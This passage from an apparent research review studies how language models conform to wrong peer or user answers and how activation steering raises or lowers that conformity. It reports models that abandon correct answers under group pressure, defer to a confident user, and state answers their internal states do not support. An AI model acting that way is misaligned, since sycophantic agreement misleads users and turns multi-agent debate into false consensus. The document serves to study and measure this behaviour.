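The readouts cover only cases in which the model gave in. All four were statistically distinguishable from zero, but Llama's was negligible. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original bridge also persisted when the pressure continued. Among cases where the model gave in every time, the readout fell from 0.86 in the first round with peers to 0.54 in the third.

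The table is only weak evidence that models conform less when they retain more of the premise. The two extremes fit that pattern, but the middle two models do not, and the researchers used different layers and prompt formats across models. Qwen3.5-4B's high figure comes from only 54 cases, all on questions where the bridge was easier to read from the start.

The Sagrada Familia example also makes the typical case look simpler than it was. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals. They switched on questions about facts such as the country of a person's birth city, where the peers' answer fits many different bridges.

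Models that gave in also represented the peers' bridge, the counterpart of Italy in the example, though Llama again did so only negligibly. This cannot show that they had worked out the peers' premise, because the peers' answer implied a particular bridge only on questions about capitals. Those questions produced just 14 cases of conformity, all in Qwen3.6-27B, with no clear sign of the peers' bridge.

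### Hiding the earlier answer

In the main experiment, the model's first answer stayed visible when it answered again. The model could therefore have recovered Spain from the word Madrid in the prompt, without representing the Sagrada Familia. To test this, Ni and Zou replaced the first answer with "(answer submitted)". In another version, they left out the solo round, so the model's first answer came after the peers' answers.

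| Model | Conformity rate, first answer visible / hidden / absent (%) | Bridge readout, visible / hidden / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 / 89 / 62 | 0.85 / 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 / 73 / 77 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 / 36 / 43 | 0.24 / 0.37 / 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 / 71 / 60 | 0.03 / 0.25 / 0.39 |

Every model that gave in, including Llama, still represented the original bridge to some extent when its first answer was hidden. The models can therefore compute the premise from the question alone while stating an answer that does not follow from it.

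Hiding the one word that gave a model's earlier answer also changed how often it conformed. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see that answer and on 89 per cent when it could not. Deutsch and Gerard's students similarly made few socially influenced errors after writing down their own judgment. But Qwen had already answered in both versions, so the difference came from seeing the earlier answer.

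Batra and colleagues found independent evidence that models give extra weight to their own earlier statements. They swapped the labels on two responses so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own previous answer. This roughly doubled the odds that Qwen3.5-9B would give the answer in that text, tripled them for Llama-3.1-8B and nearly quadrupled them for Gemma-4-E4B. Moving a response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

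Given that result, it is puzzling that hiding Llama's first answer made it conform less in the hidden-answer test. Ni and Zou used a chat format for Llama and a plain transcript for the other models, so the format may be partly responsible. Still, experimenters cannot assume that leaving the first answer visible makes every model more independent.

### What high and low readings mean

The readout depends on the cut-off of 100 tokens. If only the top 10 tokens count, it falls to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other three models. With the top 500, the readouts are 0.70, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.21, in the order of the tables. Much of the evidence therefore comes from entities that rank above comparable ones but far below the words the model is about to write.

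Ni and Zou also compared ranks without a cut-off. With the Jacobian lens, the original bridge ranked higher than the control by a factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B, 3 in Qwen3.6-27B, 7 in Gemma and 3.5 in Llama. The logit lens did about as well as the Jacobian lens by this measure in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly better in Gemma. The finding that models retain the bridge is therefore better supported than the claim that only the Jacobian lens can detect it.

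The bridge readout can fall near zero even when the group hasn't persuaded the model. In one control, a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed, without offering any reason to change their minds. They almost always complied. The readout fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. A model that has been told what to write may not need to work out the answer, in which case there is no intermediate step to find.

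A high reading is more informative, but it does not show that the model privately disagrees. The question points to Spain, so a model could represent Spain while treating Rome as the answer. A stronger test is whether the model can still use the premise. Injecting the bridge's direction restored some original answers in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma or Llama, so the evidence that a model complied without accepting the group's answer is strongest for Qwen.

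The studies of private answers and private states can both be right, because the same model could show both effects. Huang and colleagues found that models often give the false answer even when no peer can see it, and Ni and Zou found that a model that has switched to the false answer can still represent a premise of the true one.

### Does pressure suppress correct reasoning?

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that peer pressure works mainly by suppressing features of the model's normal reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to split an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, a group of features that respond to humanities questions became less active under every form of strong pressure. This suppression seems to conflict with the survival of a premise.

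The findings are compatible if suppression means weakening rather than erasure. Ni and Zou compared the bridge readout on the same questions when a model gave in to its peers and when its peers had agreed with it. When the model gave in, the readout fell to 89 per cent of its level under agreement in Qwen3.5-4B, 52 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, 28 per cent in Gemma and 6 per cent in Llama, the model that both teams studied.

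The two teams also looked for different representations. Kumarappan and Mujoo used frozen probes to test whether the final state represented the correct letter, while Ni and Zou looked in earlier layers for an entity needed to reach the answer. A model can stop representing the letter while still representing the entity. Llama's readout of 0.25 when its first answer was hidden shows that even the loss of the letter depends on the prompt.

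The representation of a model's own answer can also weaken when the model does not conform. When all the peers agreed with Llama but one mentioned that "some say" the bridge is a different entity, the readout fell from 0.52 to 0.20, although Llama did not change its answer. Competing material in the prompt may therefore be part of the reason features weaken under pressure. Measuring both kinds of evidence on the same questions would be the most direct way to settle how much reasoning survives, but neither team did so.

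### Answers that change before the reasoning

When Batra and colleagues forced models to answer before writing any reasoning, that answer often already matched the changed answer they went on to give. So although models often explain in the transcript why they changed their answers, those explanations may not show whether they accepted their peers' arguments. The table shows, for each model, the share of changed answers that the early answer already matched.

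| Model | After reading peers (%) | When reconsidering alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

When the new answer was readable before the explanation, the explanation could not have produced the change, although it might have reversed it. In a comparison of changes on the same questions, the two conditions still differed by 41 points in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 36 in Gemma.

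Part of the gap probably arises because the prompt contains the peers' answers. A model that has just read "B" from two peers has an obvious alternative to choose, while a model reconsidering alone must find one itself. The test therefore shows when a new answer becomes available, but not whether the model has accepted it.

In Qwen, adding neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap intact. Inserting the model's reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap from 43.0 to 4.6 points. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that only relevant reasoning preserves the effect. But most of the reduction came from the condition in which Qwen reconsidered alone, where early matches rose from 22.3 to 48.0 per cent. They do not explain this rise.

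A peer's reasoning influenced Qwen more than the peer's bare answer did, even though Qwen's new answer was often readable before it had written any argument of its own. Qwen's preference moved towards the peer's answer by 1.31 units of log-odds when it saw only the reasoning and by 0.59 when it saw only the answer.

### How much evidence agreement provides

Three models that agree after a debate provide three pieces of evidence only if each could have been wrong without the others. Suppose each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time and all three are wrong 2.7 per cent of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, a unanimous answer is no more reliable than one model's answer, because the majority is right 70 per cent of the time and all three are wrong 30 per cent of the time.

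The number of effective independent voters expresses where a group falls between these extremes. If $n$ votes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $\sigma^2(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal for three voters gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

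Three voters count as three if they are uncorrelated, but if $\rho = 0.9$ they count as 3/2.8, or 1.07. Batra and colleagues measured that value in all three of their models after three rounds of debate, based on how often the copies were right or wrong together.

Some of this dependence arises without debate, because copies of one model tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. Even without communication, they counted as only 1.27 to 1.62 voters. The effect of debate was clearer on questions where the copies initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, debating groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters on these questions, while groups whose members reconsidered separately counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

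More agreement brought little extra accuracy. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in Qwen and Gemma compared with a majority vote before discussion. The 0.5-point gain in Llama was too small to distinguish from zero. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering separately. The rate was 9.8 per cent instead of 6.6 in Qwen, 19.2 per cent instead of 11.8 in Llama, and 3.6 points higher in Gemma.

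Debate mostly strengthened the position that started with more support. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. When that majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously endorsed its answer in 76 per cent of cases. Without communication, the figures were 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama.

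Silent dissent and dependence are separate reasons to distrust a unanimous group. Even if debate sincerely persuaded every copy, their agreement would add little evidence, because one copy's error could have spread to the others. Reading the models' internal states does not recover the lost independence either. In free debates among three copies, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens to infer a hidden vote for each copy. In the first round after the copies read one another's answers, a vote based on these readings was no more accurate than the stated vote in any of the four models. In Qwen3.5-4B, the hidden votes were right 71 per cent of the time and the stated votes 76 per cent.

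## How far can activation steering raise or lower conformity?

A model's internal state can contain part of an answer that the model no longer gives. Researchers can try to restore that answer, or weaken the group's, with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream or subtracts one while the model runs. In the few experiments that come close to testing group conformity, steering weakened the group's answer much more than it restored the correct one. Steering can also make models agree more with a majority, but the evidence comes from experiments that measured agreement on a scale, not from factual questions that the models had answered correctly on their own.

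### How steering works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same question with and without a unanimous wrong group.
2. At one layer and one position, usually the last token, compute the difference-in-means direction $v$ that points from the prompts without the group to those with it.
3. While the model answers a new question, change its state $h$ at that layer to

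$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

4. Try several values of $\alpha$ on some of the questions, then measure the effect of the best value on questions that played no part in the choice.

With this $v$, a positive $\alpha$ should raise conformity and a negative one should lower it. The actual effect may be different, because $v$ contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, which may include more than conformity.

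The size of $\alpha$ matters as much as its sign. In the earlier example, the model's states have two numbers and average (2, 1) without a group and (5, 5) with one, so $v$ is (3, 4). Subtracting $v$ once from the group state (6, 4) gives (3, 0), which is close to the states without a group. Subtracting it four times gives (−6, −12), which is unlike any state the model normally produces. The answer may then change because the later layers cannot process such a state properly. Researchers can check for this by adding a random vector of the same length instead.

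*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023) describes an early experiment on sycophancy. It used 5,000 pairs of texts in which an imaginary user gives an opinion and the answer either agrees or disagrees. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the two at layer 29 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, a base model. Adding the vector lowered the model's performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and subtracting it improved performance. When asked where fortune cookies came from, the model answered China with the vector added and said that nobody knows for sure with it subtracted. The post suggests that agreeing with opinions and repeating misconceptions share a direction. A commenter pointed out that it did not compare the vector with an unrelated one.

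### Subtracting the direction of group pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo applied the method to peer pressure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the model's average state without pressure from its average state under pressure at layer 25, then subtracted four times the difference from the model's state under pressure. The probability of the group's wrong answer fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 10.5. The other 22 points went to the two wrong options that no peer had supported.

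This can happen because a model uses softmax to turn scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the group's answer has a score of 3, the correct answer 1 and the other two options 0.5 each. The group's answer then has a probability of 77 per cent, the correct answer 10 per cent and the other two 13 per cent combined. Now suppose steering lowers the score of the group's answer by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

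| Option | Score before | Probability before (%) | Score after | Probability after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's wrong answer | 3 | 77 | 1 | 31 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 10 | 1 | 31 |
| Other two wrong answers together | 0.5 each | 13 | 0.5 each | 38 |

The group's answer has lost most of its lead, but the model is still wrong more than two thirds of the time. The correct answer has not become more likely relative to the two remaining options.

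In the real experiment, the correct answer did even worse than in this example, receiving 10.5 of the 32.5 points that the group's answer lost, or 32 per cent. An even split among the three other options would have given it 33 per cent, so the average result gives no sign that the subtraction favoured the correct answer over the other two.

An averaged direction is poorly suited to restoring a particular answer because the correct letter varies between questions, and most of the letter-specific information cancels out in the average. Activation patching avoids this by using the model's state on the same question without peers. At layer 25, patching restored nearly all of the probability that the correct answer had lost, whereas 10.5 points would be only about 14 per cent of that loss.

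Steering at layer 25 may also come too late, because the group's influence has already reached the final position by then and only seven layers remain to change the answer. If Kumarappan and Mujoo kept the direction at its natural length, as their definition implies, they removed four times the average shift that the peers had caused. They report no comparison with a random vector of the same length, so some of the 32.5 points may reflect general disruption.

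In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) counted the correct answers that steering restored instead of measuring probabilities. They gave MedGemma-27B, an open-weight medical model, 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. When they added a sentence saying that most of the model's colleagues believed a particular wrong answer, the model switched from the correct answer to that one on 135 questions.

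For these 135 questions, they averaged the difference between the model's states with and without the added sentence, then subtracted twice that average at one layer at a time. Before layer 20, this restored almost no correct answers. At layer 29, the best of the model's 62 layers, it restored 21.9 per cent, or about 30. When they steered the model on the same questions without the added sentence, it kept 91.2 per cent of its correct answers and lost about 12. Stronger steering at layer 29 made its answers collapse altogether. Sorting the cases into clusters and using a separate vector for each cluster raised the share of restored answers to 29.2 per cent.

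These results show that subtraction can sometimes restore the correct answer itself. But Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz used the same 135 cases to compute the single vector, pick the best layer and test the vector, so the share of restored answers would probably be lower on new questions. The social pressure was also mild, since the prompt reported a majority but showed no individual answers.

### Does pressure suppress the model's reasoning?

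Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried a more selective intervention, using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features at layer 19. On 50 questions with named peers, they took the 100 features that pressure had changed most, reset each to its average value without peers, and converted the features back into a state.

Because the conversion is imperfect, passing the state through the autoencoder lowered the probability of the group's answer by 9.4 percentage points even when no features were changed. The effect of every intervention is therefore measured from this new baseline. The last column below assumes that the four options account for all the probability.

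| Features reset to their average without peers | Group's wrong answer (points) | Correct answer (points) | Other two wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that changed most in either direction | −21.9 | +3.5 | +18.4 |
| 100 that had fallen under pressure | −15.6 | +1.8 | +13.8 |
| 100 that had risen under pressure | −2.3 | +0.3 | +2.0 |

Kumarappan and Mujoo infer from the last two rows that pressure works by suppression and does not switch on a special circuit for sycophancy. Restoring the falling features, many of which respond to humanities questions, weakened the group's answer. Turning down the rising features made little difference, although some of them respond to statements that all three models agree.

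Resetting the falling features raised the correct answer by only 1.8 points, which seems to count against the idea that it restored the model's reasoning. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that once the group's answer weakens, the model favours whichever remaining option scores highest. Another explanation is that they reset each feature to its average over many questions. On the Kant question, this might restore the signs of a typical philosophy question but not the information that Kant valued a good will. A fairer test would reset each feature to its value on the same question without peers.

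More seriously, suppression alone cannot explain which wrong answer the model chooses. In Hussain and Nielbo's data, most changed answers went to the option the peers had supported. If pressure only weakened the correct answer, the model should often have picked one of the two options that no peer had named. Something must therefore carry the group's letter to the final position, and the patching experiments suggest that attention does this.

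The autoencoder may have missed that signal. Conversion alone weakened the group's answer by 9.4 points, so some of the support for that answer may lie in the part of the state that the features leave out. The labels for the rising features are also doubtful. When the researchers tested them with short prompts they had written, only one of four features for consensus and one of five for named peers responded selectively, compared with seven of nine for ordinary reasoning.

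The direction of causation is also uncertain. Layer 19 comes just after the layers where the group's influence arrives, so some features may weaken because the answer has changed, rather than causing the change. The researchers report that between four and eight of their 31 labelled features also respond to a particular correct letter or subject. A feature that is active when D is correct could weaken because the model has switched to A.

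The results better fit a mixed account in which attention brings in the group's answer while features tied to the model's own answer weaken. Restoring 100 random features by similar amounts would help show whether the reasoning features have any special role.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz had less success changing only a few features. They removed or reduced the features that had changed most at layers 27 and 28 of MedGemma, and restored none of the 135 answers. They conclude that the colleagues' influence is spread over many features, so the model can reach the same answer without the few they removed. This fits the better result from subtracting a direction that covers the whole state, but the features that changed most may not be the ones that affect the answer most.

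### Supplying the premise behind the right answer

A steering vector specific to each question can work where an averaged one cannot. In *Silent Dissent*, after a model had given in, Ni and Zou steered it towards the unstated premise of its original answer. In the Sagrada Familia example, if the model had switched from Madrid to Rome, they would add a direction for Spain and check whether Madrid became the most likely next word.

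They used the Jacobian lens to find the direction that, on average, does most to raise the final score of a word such as "Spain". They then changed the state at the last position of the prompt to

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert d$$

where $d$ is that direction, scaled to length one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the state itself. They did this at one layer at a time, using three layers in each model. The table shows how often the original answer became the most likely one at $\alpha = 0.2$. Without steering, this happened in at most 4 per cent of cases.

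| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Premise of the original answer, such as Spain | 41 | 19 |
| An unrelated entity of the same kind | 8 | 9 |
| Random direction | 6 | 5 |

The premise had no such effect in the other two models. The original answer returned in at most 4 per cent of cases in Gemma-4-E4B and never in Llama-3.1-8B. A weak injection cannot explain this, because adding the direction for the original answer brought that answer back in 66 to 98 per cent of cases across the four models.

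The result in the Qwen models is more interesting than pushing a model towards a word and getting that word, because the model still had to recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain. It could therefore use the premise even after adopting the group's answer. The control entities also make general disruption an unlikely explanation, at least in the smaller model.

The evidence is weaker for Qwen3.6-27B. Ni and Zou chose the best value of $\alpha$ after seeing the results, and the confidence intervals for the original premise and the unrelated entity meet at 14 per cent. At higher strengths, the effect of the premise disappeared and random directions restored the original answer more often. In Llama, they tested injection only with the model's first answer visible, the condition in which the premise was hardly readable.

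Even when the method works, it supplies the premise from outside the model, so it does not show that the model's internal state still favoured a different answer from the one it gave. It also has little practical use against conformity, since anyone who knows that the right premise is Spain can usually work out the answer without steering.

### Raising agreement with a majority

Few experiments have tried to make a model conform more to a group. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) does so with a toolkit for researchers who simulate people with language models and want to control how readily each simulated person follows others. The toolkit measures this tendency with a bandwagon index from 0 to 4, then changes the model until the index reaches a chosen level.

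The index uses two kinds of scenario. One adapts Asch's experiment, and the model might be told that everyone else in the room agrees that the Earth is flat. The other places the model in a hotel where 75 per cent of guests reuse their towels. The model has five possible replies, scored from 4 for the most conformist to 0 for the least, and the index is the average score weighted by the probability of each reply. If the probabilities, from the most to the least conformist reply, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the index is 2.95.

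To find a steering direction, Liu and colleagues ran the model on many scenarios with three sets of instructions: to pretend to have the bias, to pretend not to have it, or nothing extra. They took the differences between the resulting states and extracted the main direction they had in common. They then added a multiple of it at the 15 layers where it best distinguished biased from unbiased cases. In a second version, the amount added also depended on how strongly the state already pointed along that direction:

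$$h' = h + \lambda \lvert h \cdot v \rvert v$$

They tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest index that each method reached, averaged over the four models. Fine-tuning here means learning a change in the model's weights from biased and unbiased answers, then adding or subtracting that change.

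| Method | Asch scenarios | Hotel scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, fixed amount | 1.61 | 1.16 |
| Steering, amount depends on the state | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Prompt stating the bias as a percentage | 2.77 | 3.06 |

Steering moved the index over roughly a fifth to two fifths of its scale. Stronger settings almost always raised the index, with average rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, but the size of the shift varied widely between models. In the Asch scenarios, the standard deviation between models was 0.85 for the fixed amount, more than half the average range.

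A prompt telling the model to pretend to have the bias at a given level, such as 35 per cent, covered more of the scale than steering did. Steering gave finer control. Moving from one setting to the next changed the index by an average of 0.03 to 0.07 points with steering and 0.16 to 0.18 with the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also found an effect outside multiple-choice questions. They created five simulated social media users with bandwagon indices from 2.55 to 3.13, showed them up to 15 negative posts and asked each to write a post. The users with higher indices wrote more negative posts after the same exposure. When the researchers instead told the model that it had no, little, some or much bandwagon effect, the results for the four levels largely overlapped.

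The index measures how strongly a model agrees, not how many correct solo answers it gives up, so it differs from a conformity rate. The steering direction may also represent something more general than deference to a majority, because it was derived from extreme example answers such as "I completely agree". Steering a model on the same claims without any other participants would show how much the majority matters. The hotel scenarios partly ease this concern because they involve following other guests' behaviour, not just endorsing a claim.

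Zeng warns about vectors that seem to represent consensus. Zeng computed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average activations on the conflicting instructions described earlier when a majority backed one instruction, then subtracted the average when the system prompt opposed the user. The model obeys majorities far more readily than system prompts, so adding this vector might have made it more obedient to the system prompt.

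In case studies, the effect did not depend on where the instruction came from. One pair of prompts asked for an explanation of linear regression, with one instruction to use the word "like" at least ten times and another to use it fewer than two times. When the first instruction was in the system prompt, the model used the word 20 times under strong steering. When the two instructions were swapped, it used the word 339 times, although the system prompt now called for fewer than two.

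Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following in general, and reports that even random vectors did so when they were large enough. However, most of the 339 uses come from endless repetition of the phrase "I's like a genius". In another test, strong steering shortened the reply about China's capital, but it ended as "I is a fascinating city known at the West." These changes look more like damage to the model's writing than compliance, and they occurred in only a few prompts. None of the tests measured whether the model would accept a false fact from a group.

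### Changing the model's picture of the user

Steering has raised the adoption of wrong factual answers much more clearly when the pressure came from a single user. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes an experiment with Llama-2-13b-chat, now an old model. Each conversation contained a school arithmetic problem and the model's correct answer. The user then said they were quite sure of a different number but gave no argument.

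Earlier research found that linear detectors can read the model's estimate of a user's education from its internal state. In this experiment, the steering vector raised or lowered that estimate without changing the conversation. A follow-up test reversed the numbers, so that the model had answered wrongly and the user was correct.

| Steering | Adopts the user's wrong answer (%) | Accepts the user's correct answer (%) |
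|---|---|---|
| Towards an educated user | 97 | 99.5 |
| None | 62 | 86 |
| Towards an uneducated user | 39 | 64 |
| Random vector of equal size | no change | 85 |

The random vector makes this experiment better controlled than most of those on groups. It also used 1,000 problems, at least when the user was wrong. The replies were shortest when the model gave in most often, which suggests the model did not check the arithmetic before agreeing.

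The result shows that steering can change how much weight a model gives a speaker's claim without changing the claim. A similar vector for a peer's standing might raise or lower conformity to a group, though the experiment included no peers. Steering towards an uneducated user made the model more resistant. It kept 23 more correct answers in every hundred, but it also rejected 22 more valid corrections in every hundred.

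Together, these experiments make it likely that steering can raise conformity to wrong answers, but they don't show how far. CoBRA uses a group but measures agreement on a scale. The arithmetic experiment counts the correct answers the model abandons, but it has only one user. No experiment adds a vector and then counts how often the model abandons an answer it got right alone when a unanimous group disagrees.

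### Prompts and steering as shifts in belief

Peers' answers change a model through its prompt, and steering changes it from inside. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that both do the same thing, which is to shift the model's belief between two possibilities. By belief they mean a probability that predicts what the model will write. In their account, text in the prompt acts as evidence, while steering changes the starting probability, or prior. The two effects add up when expressed as log-odds:

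$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa} + a m$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting point, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ is the steering strength. $\gamma$ and $a$ set how much $N$ and $m$ count. A positive $\kappa$ makes each further example add less than the one before.

A hypothetical example shows how this might work with peers. Suppose the log-odds of a model adopting the group's answer are −2 with no peers, and that $N$ peers add $\sqrt{N}$. Four peers then bring the log-odds to zero, so the model is equally likely to give in or hold out. If steering subtracts 1 from the log-odds, it takes nine peers to reach that point, because $\sqrt{N}$ must now equal 3. If steering adds 1, one peer is enough.

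The account also explains why the same vector can stop the model from conforming on one question but not on another. If the peers have brought the log-odds of conforming to 1, the model adopts their answer 73 per cent of the time, and subtracting 2 lowers this to 27 per cent. If the log-odds are 5, the same subtraction lowers the rate only from 99 to 95 per cent. Whether steering works therefore depends on how close each answer was to changing, and a small increase in strength can suddenly flip many answers near the boundary.

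Bigelow and colleagues tested their account on role-play rather than conformity. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a character, such as a narcissist, answering yes or no to statements about itself, and measured how often the model continued in character. At the same time, they added or subtracted a difference-in-means vector for that character. Their formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98 over five characters. It also predicted how many examples the model would need before it switched to answering in character, with a correlation of 0.97.

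The arithmetic experiment allows a rough check in a setting closer to conformity. In log-odds, steering towards an educated user raised the model's agreement by 3.0 when the user was wrong and by 3.5 when the user was right. Steering the other way lowered it by 0.9 and 1.2, respectively. The shift was similar whether or not the user was correct, as expected if steering changes the starting point and not the evidence. But the rises were about three times as large as the falls, whereas a simple linear effect should have made them equal because the vectors had the same length in both directions. These figures are only approximate because averaging rates over many problems can distort log-odds.

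Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula held only for moderate steering strengths, and usually in only one or a few layers. In one further model, phi-4-mini-instruct, they found no clear effect of steering. The formula also describes averages better than individual answers. The influence of peers may follow a different curve, since Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that increasing the number of participants from five to ten changed little.

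The account covers only two possibilities, such as being in character or not, and this is its largest gap for conformity. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the group's answer, the correct answer or another wrong one, so at least three outcomes matter. The formula would need a separate score for each option, as in the softmax example. A vector would then have to lower the score of the group's answer and raise that of the correct answer relative to the other options. It is not obvious how an averaged direction could do this when the correct letter changes between questions.

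## How reliable is steering, and what else does it change?

Steering experiments usually report an average over many questions, which can improve even when many individual answers get worse. For example, if a vector raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 2 on seven questions and lowers them by 1 on three others, the average effect is +1.1.

When Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted their pressure direction, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 10.5 points. That average could come from a gain of about 10 points on every question, or from a gain of 65 points on a fifth of the questions and a loss of about 3 points on the rest.

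### Questions that move the wrong way

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) showed that steering vectors pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on many inputs. The answer format was part of the cause. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled with a particular letter, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the data used to make the vectors.

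Braun measured how often steering moves the model in the wrong direction, using 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour had its own two-answer questions, such as whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week. For 250 questions per behaviour, Braun ran the model once with each answer filled in and subtracted one internal state from the other at layer 13. The average of these differences was the steering vector. Braun then added this vector on 500 new questions and checked whether the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction.

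Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3 per cent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 per cent for the least reliable, and 50 per cent is what a vector with no consistent effect would produce. This happened with all seven of Braun's prompt styles.

What did predict success was how well the individual differences agreed with one another. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference for question $i$ and $s$ is the steering vector,

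$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, s)$$

Suppose three questions give the differences (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 3). Their average is about (3.7, 3.3), all three point almost the same way as it does, and the agreement is 0.99. If the third difference were (−4, −3) instead, the average would shrink to about (1, 1.3), the cosines would be 1, 0.96 and −0.96, and the agreement would fall to 0.33. Adding this average vector would probably push the model away from the intended answer on the third question.

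Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Their vectors also stabilised after fewer training examples. Researchers can calculate agreement before steering, so a low value is an easy early warning that steering may be unreliable.

The link between agreement and the size of the effect may partly reflect the length of the vector. Conflicting differences cancel, so in the example the vector shrinks from a length of 5.0 to 1.7. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement also received a weaker push. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), giving vectors the same length removed much of the difference in their strength. But length cannot fully explain the link, since there is no obvious reason why a stronger push would move fewer questions in the wrong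 direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked.

No agreement figure is known for a conformity direction. Agreement could well be low on multiple-choice questions, because part of each difference depends on which letter the peers named.

The same steering vector can have opposite effects on different questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* describes a vector built to make Gemma-3-4B, a base model, favour correct answers on questions about social bias and safety. The vector instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when it was wrong.

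This would be a serious obstacle if it held under group pressure. A unanimous wrong group often leads the model to assign the group's answer the higher probability, so a vector meant to promote the correct answer could instead strengthen the group's answer on the questions where the model had given in. The experiment included no peers, so this is only a possibility.

### Variation between models

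*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three established steering methods on many more models than their inventors had. One method, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On a version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question, DoLa raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 26 to 32 per cent. Even with the best settings the researchers could find for each model, it left Llama 3 8B at 32 per cent and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44 to 39 per cent.

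The other two methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector meant to replace the examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Results again varied widely, and several families showed no improvement or got worse.

None of the three methods subtracts a difference in means, so these figures are not direct evidence about conformity. But they weaken the assumption that a method that works in one model family will work in another. The success of steering also depends on the behaviour. Braun reports that earlier researchers found largely the same behaviours easy or hard to steer in a Llama model and a Qwen model.

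The few results on conformity also vary by model. The premise injections in *Silent Dissent* worked only in the two Qwen models, although the premise was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model.

### Self-correction and incoherence in larger models

Most steering experiments on conformity used models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest had 27 billion. Two findings suggest that larger models may respond differently.

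In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered ordinary questions. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards human body positions. The model began by explaining how to stand and sit. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability correctly, although the steering was still on.

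Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers and successfully corrected itself in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. No model corrected itself in 7,892 trials without steering, so the restarts were not just a stylistic habit. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the 70B model's rate of repeated attempts to 31.7 per cent.

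To look for a cause, McKenzie and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find 26 features that were more active when an answer was off-topic. Setting all 26 to zero cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25 per cent and left the quality of first attempts unchanged. Removing random features that were active about as often did not reduce the rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most repeated attempts still occurred without them.

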